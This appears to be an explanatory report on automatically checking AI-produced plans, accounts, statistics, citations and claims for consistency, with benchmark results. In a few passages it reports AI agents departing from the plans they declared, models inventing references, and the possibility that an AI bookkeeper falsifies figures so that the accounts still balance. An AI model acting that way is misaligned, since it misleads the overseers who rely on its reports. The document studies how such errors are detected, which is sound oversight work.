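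Checking an intermediate result can also prevent an early mistake from spreading. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, made a sign error near the start of four linked problems about electrons in atoms and solids, and failed all four. The first problem was to build a program that calculates the properties of atoms. Testing the program on hydrogen, whose energy levels are known exactly in the standard textbook model, might have exposed the error before the other three problems relied on its results.

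Some disagreements would remain after all these checks. In two of the problems, the wording left a convention open, so different answers could both be right, and the researchers adjusted the answer key to allow for this. In a problem about particles drifting in a swirling fluid, Opus 5.5 took the particles' starting conditions from a related paper instead of using the ones the problem specified. A flawless solution for the wrong starting conditions would still have the right units, behave properly in every limit and obey every conservation law. The quickest way to find that mistake is to compare the first lines of the solution with the question.

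## Rules that a whole plan must satisfy

Each step in a plan changes the situation, so whether a step is possible depends on what happened before it, whereas a line in a derivation stays true once proved. For example, the instruction "Load the parcel onto the truck" can be followed at nine o'clock but not at ten if the truck left at half past nine. A program can find this kind of mistake by working through the plan and keeping track of where everything is.

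### Simulating a plan

The program needs a description of the problem, which researchers usually write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It has three parts:

- The *starting state* lists the facts that are true at the beginning.
- Each *action* has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes.
- The *goal* lists the facts that must be true at the end.

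VAL, the standard checker for such plans, applies the actions in order from the initial state. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), it tests whether each action's preconditions hold and, if the whole plan can run, compares the final state with the goal.

Suppose a truck and two parcels, A and B, are at a depot, and both parcels have to get to the station. Loading a parcel requires the parcel and the truck to be in the same place. An AI system proposes five steps:

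| Step | Truck | Parcel A | Parcel B | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | depot | depot | depot | |
| 1. Load A at the depot | depot | in truck | depot | yes |
| 2. Drive to the station | station | in truck | depot | yes |
| 3. Load B at the depot | station | in truck | depot | no |
| 4. Unload A at the station | | | | not reached |
| 5. Unload B at the station | | | | not reached |

Delivery companies take all of these steps every day, and nobody could find fault with step 3 by reading it alone. But it violates the invariant that each parcel is in exactly one place at a time. Parcel B is still at the depot when step 3 begins, because nothing has moved it, and it would also have to be at the station to go into the truck.

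According to *SCOPE* (2026), a validator like VAL reports which action failed, which preconditions it violated and which goals remain unmet. Here it would report that step 3 failed because the truck was not at the depot, and list the undelivered parcels. The report doesn't determine how to fix the plan, since either swapping steps 2 and 3 or sending the truck back for B would work. Because a problem can have many valid plans, *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL, without comparing it to a reference answer. But a valid plan can be wasteful, so for problems that ask for the lowest-cost plan, *ProtoReasoning* also has to run a separate planner to find the minimum cost.

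Checking a plan usually takes much less computation than finding one, because the validator checks a single sequence of actions while a planner may have to search through a huge number. *PDDL2.1* (2011) reports that the 2002 planning competition had about 5,000 plans to check, which made automated checking essential.

Anyone who uses a validator to check plans has to trust the validator itself. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that planning languages are complicated and sometimes ambiguous, so people can disagree about which plans are correct. The paper presents a validator with a machine-checked proof that it follows a precise definition of the language.

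### Rules about the route and the total

A plan can reach its goal and still break a rule on the way. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds such rules to standard planning puzzles. In one puzzle, an agent can reach a red ball in four actions when there are no added rules. The shortest plan takes 14 actions when the agent must also never unlock the green door, must visit room 1 at some point, and must then make sure that a purple box ends up in room 3. The model DeepSeek R1 proposed a plan that broke the rule about the box.

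An ordinary validator can check such rules once they are converted into facts about the state. For example, to require that a truck refuels at some point, you can add the fact "has refuelled", make it an effect of refuelling, and include it in the goal. Mantenoglou and colleagues use a program to convert the rules.

A limit on total spending is another rule that applies to the whole plan. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a three-day trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford, Illinois, with a budget of $1,700. The first day costs $684, with $474 for the flight and $210 for a room. Suppose the second day costs $490 and the third, with the flight home, costs $560. None of these amounts is extravagant, but they add up to $1,734, which is $34 over budget. Three people who each planned one day would notice this only if they shared their amounts.

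Bui and colleagues found that a language model planning five-day trips one day after another stayed within budget 98% of the time on day 1, but only 42% of the time on day 5. Their system gives each day to a separate copy of the model, and a shared ledger rejects any booking that would exceed the total budget. This system stayed within budget 91% of the time on day 5.

The ledger accounts for only part of the improvement, because the separate copies also had less text to keep track of and a coordinator suggested a budget for each day. But removing only the program that keeps the ledger, which also blocks repeated venues and inconsistent transport, lowered the share of fully correct trips from 52.8% to 43.2%.

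It's less clear how often budgets cause failure. The paper's main text attributes 45% of failures to them. Its appendix gives 34.0% for 200 failures that the researchers reviewed by hand, and 31.6% for 637 that a program classified. The count of 637 is doubtful, since the reported pass rate implies only about 473 failures among the 1,000 test trips. The best estimate seems to be about a third.

### Trips with many rules at once

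Timetables create longer chains of dependence than budgets do. *WorldTravel* (2026) tests plans for trips in five European cities, with more than 15 linked rules per trip on average. One rule is that if activity j follows activity i, then

start of j ≥ end of i + travel time + arrival buffer.

If a museum visit ends at 12:30 and the next venue is 25 minutes away with a 30-minute security queue, a tour there can't start before 13:25. A 13:15 tour would require an earlier museum slot, which may be sold out or clash with breakfast. GPT-5.2 produced a workable timetable for 32.67% of the 150 trips. People succeeded 77.86% of the time on a sample of 30.

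*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 800 trip requests, 267 of them impossible. A program checked every itinerary against a fictional database of flights, hotels, attractions and cars. The best of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, satisfied every rule on 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 also recognised 97.0% of the impossible requests and gave the right reason. Stronger models have come out since both studies.

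Most of GPT-5.6's remaining failures involved needs that the traveller hadn't stated. It failed to meet them on 53.7% of the requests where they applied, while its next most common failure, leaving too little travel time, affected 13.3%. *TREK* can check these needs only because it has a table of what each of 13 types of traveller requires. A luxury traveller, for example, needs a five-star hotel with amenities such as a spa or a gym. Somebody would have to write such a table to run the same check outside a benchmark.

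Even the simple rules needed adjusting. The database lists a minimum visit length for each attraction, but enforcing it in full would have rejected 26% of the timed visits in the human-approved itineraries. Qi and colleagues therefore cap the required time at one hour, which avoids those false alarms but accepts a one-hour visit to a museum that needs three. They also found that an earlier travel-time rule could wrongly accept a schedule with the same gap between all activities, because it required more time for a journey of 300 km than for longer ones. The corrected rule requires 45 minutes for 30 km and almost three and a half hours for 300 km.

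### Using VAL to train a planner

VAL can also score plans during training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small language model, and ten types of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and parking cars. One version of the model only learned to imitate plans from a conventional planner. Another imitated plans briefly and then practised on its own, with VAL's verdict as the reward:

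| VAL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid and reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Can be carried out but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| Violates a precondition | −0.1 |

On 1,000 new problems of the same ten types, the imitating model produced valid plans 82.9% of the time and the rewarded model 78.1%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the rewarded model, which wrote its plans in a shortened format that made imitation harder. Imitation alone reached 72.2% in that format. The effect of the reward varied widely by problem type. Compared with imitation in the same format, success rose from 4% to 92% on stacking blocks but fell from 62% to 14% on parking cars.

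On 500 problems of two unfamiliar types, every version of the model scored 0%. The plans were well formed and rarely violated a precondition, but they wandered or looped without reaching the goal. The reward gives partial credit for this behaviour, but it probably isn't the cause, because the model that had only imitated plans failed in the same way. The experiment used one small model and two unfamiliar types of problem, so it can't settle whether this kind of training could ever teach general planning. It does show that a high pass rate on familiar problems can be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones.

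### Plans written in ordinary language

Most plans aren't written in PDDL, so someone has to translate them before a program can check them. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models do this. The model turned each plan and its setting into a formal system of states and transitions, and turned the goal into a formula requiring that the goal eventually becomes true. A *model checker*, a program that searches such a system for violations of a formula, then tested the plan. If the translation had a syntax error, the result was "unknown". For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to judge the plans directly:

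| Model | Method | Undecided | Accuracy on decided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translate and check | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o | judge directly | 0% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | translate and check | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5 | judge directly | 0% | 99.59% |

The accuracy figures leave out the undecided plans. If those count as failures, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict for about 89% of all plans, so the formal check did worse than asking the model directly. About nine in ten of the wrong verdicts were false alarms.

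Translating a plan into a formal language may still be worthwhile when the plan is too long for a model to judge reliably, and a person can inspect the translation. But the model checker only checks the translation, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do.

### When the description of the world is wrong

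A validator tests a plan against a description of the world, so it can't detect mistakes in the description. Suppose the description of the delivery problem doesn't require the truck and the parcel to be in the same place for loading. Step 3 then passes, even though it loads parcel B from the depot into a truck at the station. Steps 4 and 5 also pass, and the validator accepts the plan. Every state the validator records even satisfies the rule that each parcel is in exactly one place, because loading removes B from the depot and puts it in the truck at the same moment.

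People who write such descriptions easily leave out what seems obvious. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which deals with emergency response, warns that a planning file may state the wrong number of responders or omit constraints that people take for granted. The data can also be wrong. Bui and colleagues found 142 rooms priced at $0 in their travel database. In one failed trip, the agent booked a $0 "penthouse" of 100 square feet, and the trip easily passed the budget check with a total of $610 against a budget of $1,700. *WorldTravel* deliberately leaves out random delays, so a timetable with no spare time all day counts as feasible.

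Comparing two descriptions can reveal some mistakes. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that proves whether two descriptions can be used to solve the same problems, and it took less than 43 seconds in each case tested. But two descriptions can share a mistake. *SCOPE* instead runs the plan in a simulator after the formal check and uses the results to correct both the plan and the description. A delivery company could do something similar by scanning parcels. If parcel B should be in the truck according to the description but is scanned at the depot, either the description is wrong or the driver made a mistake in carrying out the plan.

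### Whether an agent followed its plan

Checking a plan beforehand is also less useful if the agent does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then carry out tasks such as tidying a simulated house or fixing software. A program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It allowed extra actions between steps, but counted the plan as followed only if all the steps it could match occurred in the planned order.

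On three of the four sets of tasks, agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. (The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out the lowest result.) Agents followed longer plans less often. In the simulated house, one model followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the program was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the program is about as good as a human judge, but it also means that the human judgements are too unreliable to show whether the program is right.

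In one run, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa, then find a second one and put it there too. The agent tried to take both pillows from an armchair before going to the sofa, put one down, and went back for the other. People would disagree about whether it followed the plan. The program can't settle this because it checks the order of the actions, not whether they worked. It is much clearer whether both pillows ended up on the sofa, so an overseer would do better to check the results a plan should produce at each stage.

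Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. With DeepSeek-V4, agents that had to stick to a fixed plan completed 56% of the household tasks, while those that could revise the remaining steps completed 63%. When another language model scored the plans beforehand, its scores predicted success poorly, with a correlation never stronger than 0.18.

### Projects, policies and research programmes

Bui and colleagues suggest that their approach would also work for supply chains, software development and the design of experiments, though they tested it only on trips. Many real plans do contain amounts, dates and dependencies that a program could check:

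| Plan | What a program can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Building a clinic | Costs fit the budget, no crew is in two places at once, and the inspection comes before the opening | Whether the cost and time estimates are realistic |
| Free bus travel for teenagers | Funding covers the expected journeys, and the law takes effect before the passes do | How many teenagers will use it, and whether it is a good use of the money |
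| A series of psychology experiments | There are enough participants, and ethical approval comes before recruitment | Whether the experiments can answer the question, and whether the question matters |

Some of these checks can catch mistakes that are hard to see in a long document. Suppose three experiments each need 400 participants, nobody may take part twice, and the laboratory has 1,000 volunteers. Each experiment is feasible alone, but together they need 1,200 people. Dependencies can also form a loop. A grant application may require pilot data, the pilot study may require a new scanner, and the laboratory may need the grant to pay for the scanner. These three requirements form a minimal conflicting set, so the work can't begin until somebody drops one of them. A short program can find such loops in a plan with thousands of tasks if somebody has listed the dependencies.

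More information would help with some items in the right-hand column more than others. A schedule that allows two weeks for ethical approval passes a check on dates even if the committee meets only four times a year. Adding the committee's calendar to the description would let the check detect this problem. A planner can also add a forecast of how many teenagers will take the bus, but the check is then only as reliable as the forecast. There is no comparable source for whether a research question matters.

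## Figures, references and claims that must agree across a document

Bookkeepers were checking documents for global consistency centuries before anyone had a computer. A balance sheet lists a company's assets (what it owns), its liabilities (what it owes) and its equity (what would be left for the owners after paying the debts), and it must satisfy

assets = liabilities + equity.

Checking that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus equity can reveal errors, even though equity is defined as whatever is left over. Bookkeepers record every transaction in two places, so the two sides are sums of different entries. The closing cash on the cash flow statement, which shows how the company's cash changed over the year, must also equal the cash on the balance sheet.

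Suppose an AI system keeps the books of a bakery, which pays 2,000 euros to have its oven repaired. A repair is an expense, so cash and equity should each fall by 2,000. The table shows the correct entry and two mistakes:

| | Before the repair | Correct entry | Cash mistyped | Repair booked as equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 14,000 | 12,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 |
| Equipment | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |
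| Total assets | 44,000 | 42,000 | 51,000 | 44,000 |
| Loan | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Equity | 29,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 29,000 |
| Loan plus equity | 44,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 44,000 |

With the mistyped figure, the two sides differ by 9,000. The cash flow statement starts at 14,000, subtracts 2,000 and ends at 12,000, which also differs from the cash line on the balance sheet by 9,000. Either check alone would have left several figures that could be wrong, but the cash line is the only one involved in both failures, so it is almost certainly the error.

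In the last column, the system has recorded the repair as a purchase of new equipment. The sheet balances and the cash is right, but the bakery's profit looks 2,000 euros higher than it was. The amounts are correct but the account is wrong, so adding up the figures can't reveal the mistake, and somebody has to look at the repairer's invoice to find it.

### Fifteen rules and thirty rules

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how many errors such checks catch. Starting from the published accounts of 43 large American companies, Panda changed one figure at a time, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%, to make 1,942 faulty sets of accounts. A program then tested 15 relationships, including the two above:

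| What the altered figure should agree with | Faulty accounts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A figure in another statement | 738 | 100% |
| A sum within the same statement | 516 | 31.0% |
| The previous year's figures | 516 | 14.2% |
| Nothing in particular (any figure could be altered) | 172 | 32.0% |
| All | 1,942 | 52.8% |

The program raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered accounts, partly because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in these accounts, left out companies whose data were inconsistent to begin with, and filled some gaps by calculation, such as by subtracting equity from assets to get total liabilities. On raw filings, the program would probably raise some false alarms.

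When the program allowed almost no tolerance, it caught changes of half a percent about as often as changes of 20%, because detection depended on whether the changed figure appeared in one of the 15 relationships. Allowing differences of up to 5% reduced the share of errors caught to 21.5%.

When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also rejected all 43 unaltered accounts, so its verdict was useless for telling altered accounts from unaltered ones.

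The cause was missing line items. Many of the additional rules require the listed items to add up to the total, which is certain only in a company's full accounts, and Panda's data contain only some of the lines. Cisco's cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills come to $18.2 billion, but its total current assets are $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion is in items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement leaves out.

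A weaker rule, that the listed items can't exceed the total, does hold for the excerpt. It would never reject correct accounts, but it would detect an error in Cisco's listed items only if they were overstated by more than 92%, so it is nearly worthless for these sums. More line items would solve the problem, and someone overseeing an AI bookkeeper can usually ask for them.

Language models can fail to allow for the missing items, even if they know some accounting. Panda gave 14 models a checklist and 105 sets of accounts, 62 of which contained an error. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was right in 39 of them. For example, the model added up Cisco's listed items correctly but reported the $16.8 billion gap as an error.

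The checklist is partly to blame, because it included a check that exactly those three items add up to total current assets. Panda also wrote a version that warns about missing items but didn't compare the models on it. The results therefore show how models respond to a misleading checklist, and the models may do much better with a good one.

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, caught all 62 errors with no false alarms. Some errors were easy to spot, though, because they introduced decimals into statements that otherwise used whole millions. For example, raising $532 million by half a percent gives $534.66 million. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms, compared with 51.6% for the 15 rules before rounding. But it was hard to predict which model would do well, since two newer Claude models flagged every unaltered account.

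Each of these errors changed a single figure. People who falsify accounts usually change several figures together so that the statements still agree, and an AI bookkeeper under pressure to make the accounts balance could do the same.

### Averages that cannot occur

Some figures in research papers constrain each other so tightly that a reader can find errors without seeing the data. Suppose a report says that 28 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7 and that their mean answer was 3.47. The answers are whole numbers, so their total is a whole number too. The two nearest totals give

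97/28 = 3.464…, which rounds to 3.46, and

98/28 = 3.50.

If no whole-number total divided by the number of people gives a reported mean of 3.47, the mean and the number of people can't both be right, even though either looks fine on its own. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) names this check after the "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random wrong decimals passes 28% of the time. With 75 people, it passes 75% of the time, although six such means would all pass only 18% of the time. With 100 or more people, the test can't detect any errors, because every mean with two decimals is possible. If means were reported to three decimals, the test would be useful for samples of up to almost 1,000.

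Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 had means they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one that appeared impossible. They requested the data for the 21 most serious cases and got enough information to check nine. All nine contained reporting errors, and eight had the kind of inconsistency the test looks for. In several cases the sample size was wrong, often because the researchers had excluded some participants but still counted them in the text. In another, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so the next group's average included one group's mean and standard deviation as if they were data from two more participants.

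The test gives false alarms when the scores aren't whole numbers. If each person's score is the average of four ratings, the report covers 112 ratings, and 389/112 does round to 3.47. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes such a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal. A critic found impossible means by treating each attractiveness score as one rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Ages recorded with decimals cause the same problem.

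### Recomputing p-values

A program called *statcheck* tests whether the numbers reported for a statistical test agree with each other. Psychologists often report results in the form "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04". The t value measures how large a difference is compared with the random variation in the data, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. Together they determine p, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for this pattern, recalculates p from the other two numbers and compares it with the reported value.

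In this example the recalculated p is about .041, so the result passes. If the article had reported p = .02, the program would flag an inconsistency. If it had reported p = .06, the program would flag a gross inconsistency, because researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, and only the recalculated value is below that threshold.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* applied the program to published articles. According to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, which summarises the results, 49.6% of the articles contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained a gross one. Of the individual p-values checked, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

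The program reads only results in the standard format, so it misses anything written differently. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a p-value was adjusted because the study ran many tests, or when the program misreads a comma used as a decimal point. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* therefore reviewed every flag by hand. Even when a flag is right, the error may be in t or the degrees of freedom rather than the p-value.

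The two checks are more informative together. Anyone can recalculate t from the reported means and standard deviations, but the result usually differs slightly from the published t because the published means are rounded. Brown and Heathers point out that if a mean is impossible and the recalculated t still matches the published one to the last decimal, the published t may be fictitious, because somebody may have calculated it from the published means and standard deviations.

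Both checks were made for readers who can't get the data. An overseer should rarely have that problem with an AI system that has just run an experiment, because they can require the raw answers along with the report and recalculate every mean and p-value, whatever the sample size.

### References to works that don't exist

The title, authors, journal and year in a reference should all match a single published work listed in an outside catalogue. If the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, it should lead to that same work. Language models sometimes invent references, and peer review often fails to catch them.

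In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 references to works that appear not to exist, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers containing such a reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The references were correctly formatted, on topic and attributed to real researchers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

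In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. Some real works are missing from every database, so a reference that can't be found isn't necessarily fake. They therefore measured what share of references went unmatched before chatbots became common, treated that as the false-alarm rate, and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. This method gives a total without identifying which references are fake, and it relies on the false-alarm rate having stayed the same.

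The two studies differ widely on how common non-existent references are. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for PubMed Central implies about one for every seven papers in August 2025. The audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which used the same archive, found about one for every 195 papers at the end of that year. Part of the difference is probably because the audit covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would have skipped any invented reference that had neither.

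Zhao and colleagues also followed preprints, which authors post before peer review, to their published versions in journals. Of the non-existent references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after publication. A lookup takes seconds, so it may seem surprising that journals don't simply run one on every submission. The difficulty is false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors:

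| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tool that caught the most bad references also flagged half of the good ones. If those rates held for PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references don't exist, only about one in 200 flagged references would be non-existent. The test used three documents, so the true figure could be very different, but other studies also needed a lot of manual checking. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated.

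Many false alarms come from errors in extracting references from PDFs. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) failed to match 939 of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. İlter classified 737 of these as real papers whose details the extraction software had garbled, and only 48 as apparently pure inventions. An AI system that writes a report can avoid this problem by supplying its references as structured data with identifiers.

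### Whether the source supports the claim

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

A program can test whether the link works, but finding the mistake requires reading the book. When six language models did this kind of reading in the study, they disagreed on 263 decisions about whether a source was relevant and 115 about whether it supported the claim.

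Automatic verifiers disagree most about which citations are unsupported, which is what a citation check is meant to find. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three verifiers on 300 sentences with citations. They largely agreed on which citations were sound, but of the citations that one verifier flagged as unsupported, another accepted 60% to 80%. A figure such as "5% of citations are unsupported" therefore means little without the name of the verifier.

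*GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, uses both kinds of check. A program confirms that each citation leads to a real source, and a language model then judges whether the source supports the claim. The researchers compared the model with two human reviewers on 131 claims where the reviewers agreed. It caught 88% of the claims that the reviewers questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. The comparison covers only claims that the model had extracted from the answers, so it can't reveal any that the model overlooked. Claims that something does not exist are also difficult, because an answer saying that no court has ruled on a question may have no source to cite.

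### Finding a conflict among claims in ordinary language

The hardest texts to check are those whose claims must agree but which contain no figures to add up or references to look up. A person or a language model has to judge whether the claims can all be true, and for long texts it will often be the model. A conflict may involve three or more claims, so asking the model about one pair at a time can miss it. He et al. instead ask the model about whole groups of claims and use the answers to narrow down which ones conflict.

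Their method relies on an algorithm called QuickXplain, which sets some claims aside and checks whether the rest are still inconsistent. If they are, it discards the claims it set aside, because the rest already contain a conflict. If the rest are consistent, the conflict depends on at least one of the claims set aside, so the algorithm splits those claims and tries again.

Suppose an incident report contains eight claims, including the three about the upgraded software library that can't all be true. These are claims 2, 6 and 7, and the other five are unrelated. If the model answers every question correctly, the search goes like this:

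| Claims judged together | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | inconsistent | there is a conflict |
| 5 to 8 | consistent | it needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 3 to 8 | consistent | it needs 1 or 2 |
| 2 to 8 | inconsistent | discard 1, keep 2 |
| 2 and 5 to 8 | inconsistent | discard 3 and 4 |
| 2, 7 and 8 | consistent | it needs 5 or 6 |
| 2, 6, 7 and 8 | inconsistent | discard 5, keep 6 |
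| 2 and 6 | consistent | it needs 7 or 8 |
| 2, 6 and 8 | consistent | keep 7 |
| 2, 6 and 7 | inconsistent | discard 8 |

Claims 2, 6 and 7 form a minimal conflicting set. With only eight claims, QuickXplain needs about as many questions as removing claims one at a time. But the number it needs grows only with the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the number of claims, so finding a conflict among three claims in a thousand takes a few dozen questions instead of about a thousand.

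The method then deletes a claim from the conflict and uses the model to check whether the remaining claims are consistent. If the model still classifies them as inconsistent, the search starts again. When a round finds several conflicts, the method first deletes the claim that appears in the most conflicts, to keep the number of deletions small.

He and colleagues compared this with simply asking a model to return the largest consistent part of a collection. The collections had about 30 claims each. Two sets came from fact-checking data, VitaminC and FEVER, and a third, RAMDocs, consists of search results that give conflicting answers:

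| Data and model | Valid claims kept, asked directly | Valid claims kept, with the search | Kept claims that were valid, asked directly | Kept claims that were valid, with the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| FEVER, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.1% | 94.7% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
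| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 88.7% |

When asked directly, models tend to delete far too much. The search helps most on VitaminC, where the contradictions come from small edits to Wikipedia articles and are easy to locate incorrectly. On FEVER, Opus 4.6 did better without it, and on RAMDocs, Sonnet 4.5 kept slightly more valid claims but also more conflicting ones.

A valid repair restores consistency, but the claims it keeps may be false. If two claims contradict each other, deleting either one restores consistency, and the scoring accepts both repairs. A method that always kept the false claim and deleted the true one could therefore get full marks. He and colleagues suggest weighting each claim so that the method prefers to delete claims from less reliable sources, but somebody then has to decide which sources are reliable.

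The method can also delete more than necessary. In these experiments it treated each collection as a single group, so each round found one conflict and deleted one of the claims involved. Suppose claim 1 contradicts claim 2 and, separately, claim 3. Deleting claim 1 would resolve both conflicts. But if the first round finds the conflict between claims 1 and 2 and deletes claim 2, the second round may find the conflict between claims 1 and 3 and delete claim 3.

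The search is mechanical, but it relies on a language model to judge whether each set of claims is consistent. He and colleagues prove that the final collection is consistent if every judgment is correct, but a single wrong judgment can mislead the search. In the example, if the model had wrongly judged claims 2 to 8 consistent, the search would have kept claim 1 as part of the conflict. The method might then have deleted claim 1, which is unrelated to the conflict, and left the conflict unresolved.

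A wrong verdict on the whole collection is worse, because the search never begins if the model calls all eight claims consistent at the start. The last question also covers all the remaining claims, the largest group the model still has to judge, and the method stops only when the model calls them consistent. Models are probably least reliable on large groups, and the search does nothing to prevent missed inconsistencies at that point.

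False alarms are easier to deal with, because when the search reports a conflict, it returns a few sentences from what may be a very long document, and a person can compare them. They may notice that two of the claims are about different dates and so don't conflict. If the conflict is real, they can look for evidence, such as the test logs, before deciding which claim to delete.

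## Consistency across answers when the truth is unknown

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an AI system's answer is right, because the event it predicts is years away or because the system is better at the task than any person. But the system's answers to separate questions can still contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned checking for such contradictions into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

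Let y₁, …, yₙ be the unknown true answers for the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The tester needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

If the correct answers to a set of questions must satisfy some constraint and a model's answers break it, at least one of those answers is wrong. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the football World Cup. A model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage has made a mistake, whatever the team's real chances are. Metamorphic relations in software testing work the same way, although software testers could often find the true answer with some effort, while the true answer to a question put to a model may be beyond human knowledge.

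### A chess engine that plays better than anyone

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human can reliably correct these scores, but a beginner can understand four rules that they should satisfy:

- *Board transformations*: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the score.
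- *Mirrored positions*: giving White's position to Black and Black's to White, along with the turn to move, doesn't change the score for the player to move.
- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change who is winning.
- *Recommended moves*: making the move that the engine considers best should hardly change its score.

| Rule | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | by more than 0.25 | by more than 0.5 |
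|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

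Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest disagreements. It found disagreements above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% under random sampling, though the share with disagreements above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%. A random sample can therefore give a fair idea of typical inconsistency and still miss most of the worst cases.

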